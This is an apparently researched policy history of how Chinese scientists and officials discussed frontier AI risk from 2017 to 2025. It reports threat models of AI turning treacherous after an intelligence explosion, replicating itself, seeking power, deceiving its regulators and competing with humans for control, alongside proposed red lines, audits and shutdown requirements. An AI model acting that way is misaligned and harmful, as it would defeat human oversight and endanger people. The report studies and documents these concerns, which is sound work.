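# How Chinese expert and elite discussion of frontier AI risk changed from 2017 to 2025

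## Development first: the 2017 plan and the early warnings, 2017 to 2022

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Frontier AI risk is the prospect of large-scale harm from such models. The main concerns are loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop a system, and help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. A small group of Chinese scientists began to worry about these dangers in the late 2010s, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). By 2025 the Communist Party had written AI safety into its policy documents, though AI development remained its first priority. Between 2017 and 2022, however, officials wrote a great deal about AI but very little about losing control of it.

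### Who takes part, and what they mean by anquan

Party leaders set the direction, often in a short phrase that officials repeat, and ministries turn it into plans and rules. The Ministry of Science and Technology, which oversees research, led on AI at first, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet, data and AI-generated content, later took over the lead. Universities, state-backed laboratories, think tanks and companies such as Baidu and Tencent contribute ideas and raise objections.

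Professors have more influence in China's policy system than technology executives do. In *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) contrasts China with the United States, where company executives often dominate the debate. Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able to shape public debate, whereas academics fill the government's advisory bodies and officials consult them on policy. Singer and colleagues write that academics are a main channel for policy ideas and that many advise senior Party figures directly. University presidents are generally Party officials, which keeps research priorities close to national ones.

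That closeness also makes experts' public statements harder to interpret. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* warns that experts avoid contradicting Party guidelines and that some may repeat a message on instruction. But experts have considerable room to speak where the leadership has not settled on a view. The article also argues that talk of AI risk is probably not a show for foreigners, since most of it was in Chinese and for Chinese audiences.

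The word anquan (安全) means both safety and security, so Sheehan writes "safety/security" where the context leaves the sense open. Researchers at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, used the word broadly in their white paper on AI security. The excerpts in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) start from Asimov's laws of robotics and then cover network vulnerabilities, data leaks, unexplainable algorithms, unemployment and threats to the political system. They also include the use of AI to censor online material and monitor public opinion. An official who promised to strengthen AI anquan could have meant any of this. In practice the immediate priority was content security, which meant keeping politically or socially unwanted material out of what AI systems produce or spread.

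### The 2017 plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation AI Development Plan on July 20, 2017. The drafters thought China was still behind in AI, which they called "a new focus of international competition," and they conceded that the country lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). They set targets in three steps.

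| By | Standing of Chinese AI | Core AI industry | Rules and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced world levels | Over 150 billion yuan | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | First laws and regulations; capacity to assess and control AI security |
| 2030 | World-leading overall; the world's primary AI innovation center | Over 1 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws, norms and policies |

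The plan therefore included a timetable for governance from the start, but it was thin compared with the industrial targets. One paragraph of the opening section covers risk, mentioning jobs, privacy, legal and social theory, and international relations. It asks officials to "minimize risk, and ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI". Two of the six items in a late chapter on "guarantee measures" also address risk. One covers laws and ethics, and commits China to studying "robot alienation" with other countries. The phrase is not explained there, but it is perhaps the plan's closest reference to machines escaping human control. The other item, on security supervision, lists the effect on employment first and social ethics later. The plan also provided for an AI Strategy Advisory Committee, which gave experts a formal channel for advice.

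Chinese start-ups received 48 percent of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups in 2017, up from 11 percent a year earlier, according to Singer and Sheehan's *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025). They call the period up to early 2020 the "Go-Go Era". Regulation stayed minimal because the leadership believed that China had to catch up first.

In Paris in 2025, Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now works on security at Tsinghua University, cited the plan as evidence that China had required safe and controllable AI since 2017 (Tsinghua CISS, *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理*). The plan does use those words. Xi Jinping used nearly the same ones in 2018, when he said that China must ensure AI is "safe [or secure], reliable, and controllable", as translated by Sheehan in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023). In October 2018, Xi also presided over a Politburo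 study session on AI. At these sessions, the Party's top leaders hear an expert lecture and the general secretary sets out a policy line. The preface to CAICT and JD Explore Academy's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) still referred to that session.

The usual reading is that leaders meant sovereign control. On this view, a "controllable" technology is one that the Chinese state commands and that foreigners cannot cut off, whether or not engineers can reliably stop it. Sheehan infers this from the contexts in which senior leaders used the phrase. Examples from CAICT's researchers support his reading. They wanted "secure and controllable" development of sensors, smart chips and basic algorithms to end a foreign "stranglehold" on the industry's foundations.

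The reading fits the leaders better than it fits their advisers. In June 2019 an expert committee attached to the science ministry published eight governance principles. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) lists "controllable" alongside transparency, explainability, robustness and resistance to tampering, which are engineering properties. The formula was loose enough for a scientist and a security official to use the same words and mean different things, which probably helped it last.

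### The first warnings

In its eighth principle, the committee also asked for research on "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI". This was two years before September 2021, when Sheehan sees the first hint of frontier AI concerns in policy discourse. It is slight evidence of earlier concern, though, because the committee named no particular danger and asked only for research.

Other groups were writing principles at the same time. The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, published in May 2019, included a clause headed "Control Risks" that called for continuous work on the robustness, reliability and controllability of AI systems. A TechNode commentary, *Beijing AI principles a step in the right direction* (2019), noted that the principles even acknowledged risks from superintelligence and from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad rather than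 narrow abilities. It found no concrete steps for putting the principles into practice.

Fu Ying, a diplomat, led work on a separate set of principles by 2019, and Singer and colleagues report that these included safe/secure and controllable AI. That December, *Understanding the AI Challenge to Humanity* (Fu, 2019) called super-smart AI "still a far reach for mankind" and dealt mostly with whether China and the United States would cooperate. She later recalled in Paris that Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt had spoken of their fears about future AI at a round table in Beijing in 2019. Treating loss of control as first of all a problem between states, she had answered that people should be able to control the machines if China and the United States worked together with the rest of the world.

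Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua and perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China, began to raise AI safety in public talks around 2020, though less often and less urgently than he would from 2023. In August 2020 Wang Yanyu, who studies the history of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, published *人工智能风险研究*, a survey of AI risk that looked ahead to dangers from "strong" AI. Wang (2020) argued that ethical constraints and corporate self-government would largely fail to contain those dangers. The survey's subtitle described AI risk research as a field that urgently needed opening up, which suggests that few people were working in it.

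### Gao Wen's paper of 2021

The most detailed warning of the period was *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), published in June 2021 in the Chinese Academy of Engineering's journal. It had seven authors, the last of them Gao Wen, who directed a major AI laboratory, was a dean at Peking University and sat on several high-level government advisory bodies. He had also lectured the Politburo at its study session on AI. An Academy consulting project on AI anquan and "autonomous controllability" funded the paper, so the language of self-reliance provided cover for work on catastrophic risk.

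The team reasoned that people could control the first version of an AGI well enough, but that the system could then design the rules of its own further development more efficiently than people could. In this process, known as an "intelligence explosion", each improvement would make the next one faster, until at some critical point computers took over the research into intelligence and the system's understanding far exceeded that of humans.

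The team argued that a weak system does as people tell it, but that nobody can be sure a system will go on obeying once it surpasses people in every ability and has consciousness. They borrowed the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when it stops. They compared people and AGI to a principal and an agent, such as an owner and a hired manager, except that AGI can adapt its strategy to its situation. Good behavior in early trials is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave later, which limits the protection that testing offers. They concluded that if an intelligence explosion does come, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic".

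They proposed countermeasures for two stages, research and use. During research, they wanted scientists to make models interpretable and to standardize designs, training methods and datasets. They also wanted explicit rules limiting what a system may do, and outside monitoring to interrupt it when its actions depart from acceptable values. For the stage of use, they proposed choosing an AGI's motives in advance. Developers might specify its goals or rules directly, limit its ambitions, start from a system with acceptable motives and then make it more intelligent, or give it a procedure for working out the right standards. They saw difficulties in most of these methods and turned to loading human values into the machine, together with international cooperation and more specialist training. They wrote that people should design "a controlled intelligence explosion" and keep its consequences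 within an acceptable range, but did not propose a halt.

Little of this was new. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the source of the treacherous turn and of the four ways to choose motives, along with Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and the American paper "Concrete problems in AI safety". The reasoning also has gaps. The team called it a "reasonable assumption" that a superintelligence might betray people but did not argue for it, although their use of the word "inevitably" depends on it. Logogram's author complains that the team used "consciousness" sometimes to mean the structure that lets people learn quickly and sometimes to mean a tendency to evade control. The critic also notes that the team called evolutionary algorithms a feasible way to instill values, then one paragraph later judged the task extremely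 difficult without emulating a whole human brain.

The paper is weak as a research program, but it matters because Gao, who had access to the top leadership, signed on to the claim that advanced AI could end in disaster by default. Nothing on the public record shows that the leadership took up the claim at the time.

### Soft norms and binding rules

Three months later, on September 25, 2021, the science ministry's expert committee issued its Ethical Norms for New Generation AI. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar of technology policy, chaired the committee. One of the six norms was to "ensure that AI is always under human control", a phrase that Xi's government adopted two years later. The committee added that humans bear ultimate responsibility for AI systems. The Norms brought the language of loss of control into an official text, but they were non-binding guidance from a body under a single ministry.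 Sheehan cautions against taking them as the view of the Party leadership.

The Party treated content security very differently. It had turned against ByteDance's news apps in 2017 because algorithms rather than editors decided what users read. In December 2020 the Central Committee called for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Eight days before the Ethical Norms appeared, the CAC and eight other bodies published guidance on governing online algorithms. On December 31, 2021, the CAC and three other bodies issued binding provisions on recommendation algorithms.

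Those provisions require platforms to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and manually intervene in their lists of trending topics. Companies whose algorithms can sway public opinion or mobilize people must file details in a government registry, including the data they trained on, and complete a self-assessment of the algorithm's anquan. Sheehan explains that the self-assessment was meant to stop the spread of material that was politically sensitive or infringed citizens' economic and social rights, though a foreign reader could easily mistake it for a safety test.

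Besides censorship, the provisions gave users the right to switch off personalized recommendations. They also gave delivery workers some protection from the algorithms that set their schedules, after journalists and academics had documented dangerous conditions. Outside experts could thus get an idea into binding law when there were visible victims and a public outcry, which scientists who warned about AGI did not have. Singer and Sheehan add that many of the provisions were too vague to enforce, though the rules gave CAC officials practice in dealing with AI companies.

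The rules on deepfakes followed the same pattern. The CAC and two ministries required providers to label synthetic content that might mislead the public, register users under their real names and keep to "the correct political direction". Tencent had persuaded officials to say "deep synthesis" instead of "deepfakes", so executives had some influence, though they used it quietly.

By late 2022 a few senior scientists had described catastrophic risk in print, and one advisory committee had asked for human control. A March 2022 document on the ethics of science from the Central Committee and the State Council also named AI as an area of particular concern, but it concentrated on ethics procedures inside research institutions and companies. Singer and colleagues believe that policymakers did see risks in powerful future systems but had more pressing risks to deal with. Sheehan places extreme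 risks at the margins of both technical and policy debate, and the scientists' own statements support his view. Gao's team acknowledged that Chinese researchers and companies cared more about developing AI than about AGI security, where China trailed the international frontier.

Even those who spoke of losing control of AI often meant more immediate problems. At the Wuzhen internet conference in 2022, Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, said people had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines became as clever as humans, but had already lost it while the machines' intelligence was still rudimentary. He was referring to the unreliability of neural networks. He saw deepfake fraud as a present danger and dismissed the idea that anyone would misuse AI to create weapons. The CAC completed its deepfake rules on November 25, 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT five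 days later.

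## Experts speak out: from ChatGPT to the Shanghai conference, 2023 to July 2024

ChatGPT showed people in China how far Chinese companies had fallen behind American ones, and it also made warnings about powerful AI easier to believe.

Henshall (2023), in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, reported that Baidu's rival chatbot, Ernie Bot, was still less capable than ChatGPT a year after ChatGPT's launch. Jeffrey Ding, who studies Chinese technology at George Washington University, told him that ChatGPT sometimes did better even on questions in Chinese. The U.S. government had also restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, which made it harder to catch up. During 2023 Chinese officials put less weight on content security and more on innovation. Singer and colleagues trace that shift to the wish to revive growth after the COVID-19 lockdowns,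 but ChatGPT probably strengthened it.

The second effect was on the experts. In 2021, Gao Wen's team had written about a kind of machine that nobody had built. ChatGPT still fell short of it, but it could write, program and answer questions on almost any subject, which made the prospect seem less remote. Sheehan (2024) finds that Chinese discussion of AI safety grew quickly in the first half of 2023. He also notes that policy advisers often cite an old Party saying, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." People who wanted more safety work therefore had good reason to avoid sounding as if they wanted to delay development.

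### The first signatures

A few did argue for delay. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Huang Tiejun, who led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and had worked on the 2021 paper with Gao, signed it, according to Logogram. So did Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

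In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a less demanding text, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) reported three Chinese names among more than 370: Zeng, Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who had moved to Tsinghua. The list of signatories in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also includes Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute. The sentence gave no mechanism, probability or remedy, which made it easy to sign, and four signatures are weak evidence of opinion in China. Singer and colleagues nevertheless believe that having senior Chinese figures on such lists helped to make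 AI safety a legitimate policy subject in China.

In June, BAAI devoted a full day of its annual conference in Beijing to frontier AI safety, and its guests included Sam Altman of OpenAI and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. In a public dialogue with Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, said the most important concern was seemingly unconstrained competition among technology companies, according to Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023). BAAI also released a new series of open-source large models at the conference. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology and a former AI researcher, spoke at the opening, according to China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* (2023). He would soon represent China abroad on frontier AI safety.

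Zeng Yi took the warning to the UN Security Council on July 18. His speech, which appears in the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), described two ways AI could cause human extinction. In the short term, he argued, people have no protection against AI that exploits human weaknesses, even though current systems are only information-processing tools without real understanding. In the long term, he warned, a superintelligence would have no practical reason to protect people, and giving it one might take decades. He asked the Council to consider a working group on AI and insisted that humans must always make the final decision on nuclear weapons.

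China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, was less apocalyptic at the same meeting, but he warned of AI becoming "a runaway wild horse" and wanted people to keep the ability to press a stop button. The quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American institute that works on the dangers of superintelligence. MIRI compiled the memo to show that China is willing to cooperate, so its selection favors evidence of that willingness. The *Global Times*, a Party-run newspaper, printed Zeng's speech the next day, which suggests at least that the authorities did not mind talk of extinction.

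### October 2023

On October 17 the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions. The same month, Xi Jinping introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of the principles China wanted for international rules. It included a call to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The general secretary was now backing nearly the same words that a ministry's advisory committee had used in its 2021 Ethical Norms.

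Besides human control, the initiative proposed testing AI systems according to their level of risk and using AI to prevent AI risks. Much of the rest concerned who would make the rules and who would have the technology. China supported discussions at the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI, and wanted countries to share knowledge and make AI available on open-source terms.

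The scientists were much blunter that month. On October 26 Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan joined Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others in releasing a paper on managing AI risks, which *Science* published in May 2024 as "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress". They warned that unchecked progress could end in large-scale loss of life and "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". They set out research needed to make AI safe and asked big technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The University of Oxford (2024) also named Zhang Ya-Qin and the legal scholar Gao Qiqi as co-authors.

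Yao, Bengio, Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin also convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. At these meetings, senior Chinese and Western scientists issue joint statements. Zeng Yi and BAAI chairman Zhang Hongjiang also signed the first statement. The group wanted governments to register all models above a certain capability and require independent audits of their developers. It also asked for "red lines". If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down every copy immediately.

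The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the statement in English and Chinese. The English version says that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", but the Chinese version uses 将 ("will") instead of "may". A translator may simply have chosen the shorter phrase, but given the stronger Chinese wording, the Chinese signatories do not seem to have softened their warning for readers at home.

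Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was surprised that Chinese academics signed the October paper, since the authorities do not usually welcome petitions. He told Henshall that he would not be surprised if they had cleared it with officials first, though he had no direct evidence of this. Approval could have meant that officials shared the academics' concern or only that they found the discussion useful.

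### Two readings of Bletchley

The same uncertainty applies to China's part in the British government's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had invited China over the objections of his predecessor, Liz Truss. Wu Zhaohui appeared on stage with the US commerce secretary at the opening, and China joined 28 other parties in signing the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories recognized that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional," and agreed to cooperate on research into the risks.

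Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organization that convenes discussions of AI safety, took China's signature as one sign that the major powers' views were converging. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) mentions it alongside a joint statement on AI with France and the plan for talks with the United States. Sheehan points to another motive for signing, which is that Chinese officials had often worried that other countries would shut China out of making the rules. The declaration placed no new requirements on anyone, so China could sign it to keep its seat whether or not its leaders were concerned about frontier AI.

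Wu's speech supports both readings. He stressed human control, but he also asked for a stronger voice for developing countries and defended the open release of models, which benefits China. He added that all nations have the right to develop and use AI, which Drexel took as a reference to the chip restrictions. Drexel thought joining the discussion might at least give China time for its own development. Robert Trager of Oxford was more hopeful, because the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on nuclear non-proliferation despite their bad relations.

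Comparing what Chinese leaders told foreigners with what they told their own officials is better evidence of their priorities than a signature that committed them to nothing. At Davos in January 2024, Premier Li Qiang spoke of red lines that AI must not cross. In March, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said countries should ensure human control of AI, among other things. But in that month's Government Work Report, which sets priorities for the whole state, Li announced an "AI+" program to spread applications and did not mention AGI or large models. Concordia AI saw convergence abroad but concluded that top leaders had not publicly given AI safety higher priority at home.

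Some of the bodies below them did raise concerns. In November 2023 the industry ministry's think tank, CAICT, warned that loss of control over large models could be catastrophic, though it wrote more about information security. A national standards committee finished its first standard on generative AI security in February 2024 and told companies to watch for models able to deceive people or copy themselves. The standard set no tests for those abilities, but it required companies to check the content of at least 4,000 samples of their training data, and 96 percent had to pass.

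When Xi and President Biden met in California in November 2023, they agreed on a government dialogue about AI, and Xi seemed serious about a channel for emergencies. The two sides held their first meeting in Geneva on May 14, 2024. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a large American delegation came with high hopes, and the Chinese side dismissed its concerns about runaway AI as academic. This account comes from four attendees who spoke anonymously two years later. A delegation may also hide its real views at a first meeting with a rival. Even so, by this account Chinese officials declined a chance to discuss loss of control with the one country whose companies were ahead of China's. The fear of exclusion therefore explains official behavior in the spring of 2024 better than shared concern does.

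### Red lines in Beijing

BAAI co-hosted the second IDAIS meeting in Beijing on March 10 and 11, 2024. There, the scientists turned the idea of red lines into a list, published in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

| Red line | What no AI system should do |
|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Copy or improve itself, or build a similar system, without explicit human approval and help |
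| Power seeking | Act to increase its own power and influence unduly |
| Assisting weapon development | Substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction |
| Cyberattacks | Carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial loss or similar harm |
| Deception | Consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines |

The other four lines depend on the one on deception, because a developer cannot test for dangerous abilities in a system that hides them. Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" leave much open to interpretation, and the group acknowledged that scientists still had to find ways to measure the lines. It put the burden of proof on developers and wanted countries to make access to their markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules. It was remarkable for Chinese advisers to sign this when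 their government was so wary of foreign control.

More people with political or commercial influence signed this time. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Zhang Peng, chief executive of the start-up Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, among the new signatories. On the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). FAR.AI ran the project that organized the meeting and did not name the officials, so this is weak evidence of their enthusiasm, especially given what happened in Geneva two months later.

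According to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #13*, neither of the two company signatories had voiced major concern about frontier risks before, and the statement did not bind their companies. Zhipu went further in May 2024. At the AI summit in Seoul, it became the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a pledge by leading developers to put safeguards on their large models.

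### How many people, and how much research

Chinese companies published little safety research compared with their American counterparts, and most of the work came from universities. Concordia AI identified 11 groups that had each produced at least three papers on frontier safety under the same senior researcher within about a year. Most were at universities, and one was at ByteDance. When Zhipu and DeepSeek released new models, they explained how they had trained the models to follow human intentions and avoid harmful content, but paid little attention to frontier risks. Concordia AI called the companies' internal practices "largely a black box".

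The amount of research was growing fast. Concordia AI counted papers and preprints with substantial contributions from Chinese authors, and found an average of six a month over seven months of 2023 and nearly 15 a month over the following six, or roughly 130 in total. Some tested whether models would help with chemical or biological weapons, and one set of tests looked for signs of power seeking. Few tried to explain how large models work internally.

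The increase probably overstates the change in what researchers cared about. Concordia AI counted only work on large models and on AI for science, so a team that had long studied the weaknesses of small models entered the count as soon as it switched to large ones. Funding for safety research was also limited. Yao and his colleagues had asked for a third of all AI research spending to go to safety. The country's main science foundation invited its first proposals on aligning AI with human values in this period, and one call offered 3 million yuan, about $400,000, for six lines of research, only two of them on safety.

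Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, studied opinion instead. They searched for the Chinese term for AGI, used the results to find related terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", and collected public statements, prioritizing officials and academics whose institutions advise the government. They collected American statements in a similar way. They found that experts in both countries worried about intelligence explosions and systems that escape human control, and that an "influential minority" of Chinese scholars were concerned about existential risk.

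That description fits the joint statements, where the same few names recur. But the study cannot show how small the minority was, because Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, set aside the debate over how likely those risks are, and said their search was not systematic. In the statements they quote, members of the US Congress spoke of existential or catastrophic risk in their own names, while the Chinese warnings of disaster came from scientists, a difference that Wasil and Durgin did not stress. One of those scientists, Zhang Ya-Qin, compared AI to nuclear technology and wondered whether people would have been better off not discovering uranium.

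### The Shanghai conference

The minority had its largest audience in July 2024 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's most prominent annual AI gathering. Yao told the opening session that people had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves. "[I]f we don’t do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said, either because of the machines' nature or because of malicious people.

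Zhou Bowen, the new director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, agreed with Yao that researchers urgently needed to shift effort toward safety. Zhou's principle is that safety and capability should advance at the same rate. He calls it the "AI-45° Law" because a graph of one against the other would rise at 45 degrees. The two have no common unit, so the principle is more useful as a slogan than as a measure. But his laboratory produced more technical safety research than almost any other institution in China.

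In Shanghai, Gao Wen described AGI as a distant possibility. This is compatible with his 2021 paper, which warned of catastrophe if such a system arrived. The date still matters a great deal for policy, because an official who expects AGI in the distant future can leave the problem to a successor. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua had a different doubt. He has often argued that machines cannot become intelligent while obeying people completely, because intelligence needs some freedom and initiative. If he is right, Zhou's two lines cannot keep rising together indefinitely.

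In a report released at the conference, Xue Lan, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other policy advisers urged governments to treat the results of safety research, such as tools for assessing risk, as public goods to fund and share widely. This proposal asked the least of the government, and officials could adopt it without slowing any Chinese company. The scientists at the two IDAIS meetings had asked for much more, including registration, audits and, at Ditchley Park, forced shutdowns.

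## Party documents take up AI safety as DeepSeek raises ambitions, July 2024 to 2025

Later in July 2024, the Central Committee held its Third Plenum, the meeting that sets economic and social policy for the next five years. The resulting decision covers AI safety in half of one sentence. ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum* puts the full document at 50 pages and 300 reform measures, with a deadline of 2029.

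### The plenum clause

In Xinhua's official English version, *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024), the Party promises to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The Chinese phrase is 人工智能安全监管制度, and Sheehan translates the clause more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", which sounds more like a plan for binding rules. BNN Bloomberg (2024) wrote of an "AI security supervision system", which could mean something different to an English reader. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) notes that the official translators chose "safety" where they had used "security" in some earlier documents. This is weak evidence of what the leaders meant, because the Chinese text has only the word anquan, which can mean either.

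The clause's position is more informative. It appears in the chapter on national security, under public security governance. That section covers disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drugs, and biosafety before ending with a sentence on cybersecurity and AI. Sheehan concludes that the Party had large-scale threats to public safety in mind. He is confident that the clause does not refer to content security, since a separate section covers generative AI content.

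His conclusion about scale is persuasive, but the clause's place in the list does not show which danger is meant. Hackers taking over an AI system that runs a power grid would fit the list as well as a system escaping human control would. The clause also does not specify which ministry would do the overseeing or which systems it covers.

Official commentaries on the decision differed in how they treated frontier AI risks. According to Sheehan, an explainer issued with the decision mentioned risks to jobs, privacy and the "norms of international relations" but no frontier AI risks. A later op-ed in the *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, was much closer to the scientists' concerns, calling for research into "frontier safety technology" and for ways to keep general-purpose large models safe and controllable. The explainer is better evidence of the leadership's views because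 it accompanied the decision, but the op-ed shows that the scientists' vocabulary was now acceptable in the Party's main newspaper.

Concordia AI also cites a Party study guide, possibly the same text as the explainer, which said that development must not sacrifice safety. *AI Policy in China*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, seems to describe this material, and reports that it mentions the EU's AI legislation, the international safety summits and some American standards approvingly. If so, Party theorists were presenting foreign safety rules as something to learn from.

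Zhuang Rongwen, the director of the CAC, was in a better position to act on the clause. On August 12, he told the state news agency what the decision meant for AI. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, he first discussed developing Chinese large models and computing power, then guiding applications, and only then keeping a safety/security "bottom line" through standards. Zhang and Li (2025), two economists at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued in *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China* that oversight would also remove institutional obstacles and release new economic growth.

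### The first framework and the companies' promises

On September 9, 2024, TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, released an AI Safety Governance Framework. The China Media Project (2024), which studies Chinese media and official language, read it as a first sign of what the plenum's oversight system might look like. The committee itself says in the introduction to the English text, SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), that it wrote the framework to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023.

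The committee divided risks into those inherent in AI and those from its use. Its long list included unexplainable decisions, false answers, leaks of state secrets, discrimination, crime and the "malicious" blocking of AI supply chains by other states. At the end, the committee wrote that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and begin "seeking to compete with humans for control". Gao Wen's 2021 paper had described a similar scenario, and now a body under China's main AI regulator had endorsed it as a possibility. But the framework was guidance without legal force, and the China Media Project called it closer to "a wishlist".

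Technical experts were working on the same risks. Concordia AI found that Chinese output of frontier safety papers reached about 18 a month in 2024. It identified 11 research groups in the field in May and 24 by December, five of them in companies.

In December 2024 the AI Industry Alliance of China, which works closely with the government think tank CAICT, announced a set of safety commitments. Concordia AI counts 17 companies that agreed to them, while Singer and Sheehan count 16. They include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and start-ups such as Zhipu AI and DeepSeek. According to *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, the companies promised to set up risk management teams, test models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their systems and do safety research. They also promised "appropriate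 safety measures for open-source initiatives".

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, saw the commitments as a sign that Chinese and Western firms were moving closer together. The promises resemble those in the Seoul pledge, which Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign, but the Chinese text set no timetable for carrying them out. Some executives may have had real concerns. At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, the head of the start-up Baichuan had compared AGI to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction.

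CAICT and several partners issued a revised version in July 2025, at a session in Shanghai hosted by CnAISDA, the Chinese network for AI safety. Secrss, a Chinese cybersecurity site, reported that the revision added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier AI risks. CAICT promised to follow up through disclosure and testing. In the official English title, the drafters translated anquan, which can mean either security or safety, as "Security and Safety".

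### DeepSeek changes the mood

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a little-known company connected to a hedge fund, released R1, a model that performed about as well as the best American ones. Chinese leaders seemed as surprised as everyone else, according to Singer and Sheehan. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, soon met Premier Li Qiang and then Xi (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Two years after ChatGPT had shown how far behind Chinese companies were, officials could believe that the companies had nearly caught up.

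The first effect was a rush to use the technology. Li had announced the AI+ program in March 2024, but it was still more a slogan than a plan. Now hospitals tried DeepSeek's models for treatment plans, hotel groups used them for customer service, and officials used them to search for missing people. Liaoning, an industrial province in the northeast, set a target of 100 billion yuan for its AI industry by 2027. Because DeepSeek let anyone download its model, a province could build applications on it without paying to train its own.

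Officials also wanted AI to help a weak economy. Venture capital investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier, so state-owned companies and indebted local governments did much of the spending. American chip controls remained a constraint. Singer and Sheehan report that a shortage of advanced chips may have delayed DeepSeek's next model.

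After DeepSeek's success, Chinese authorities supervised the company more closely, but they focused more on its people than its models. Provincial authorities reportedly screened investors before they could meet the company's leaders and told recruiters not to approach its staff. Some employees reportedly gave up their passports because they had access to information that might count as state secrets. These measures protected a national asset from foreigners but did not assess whether R1 could help someone make a weapon.

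Leaders continued to discuss AI safety amid the excitement. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared safety measures to the brakes on a car and called disorderly competition over AI a "gray rhino", meaning a probable danger with a large impact. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that high-level domestic plans for public safety and emergencies also referred to AI safety in early 2025.

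### Two Politburo sessions

The Politburo held a study session on AI in April 2025. Its only earlier one on the subject was on October 31, 2018, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research center that translated the official readout. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, a specialist in computer vision and computing architectures, gave the 2025 lecture. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* says he has rarely discussed large models in public, and takes his selection as a sign that the leadership was interested in AI more broadly.

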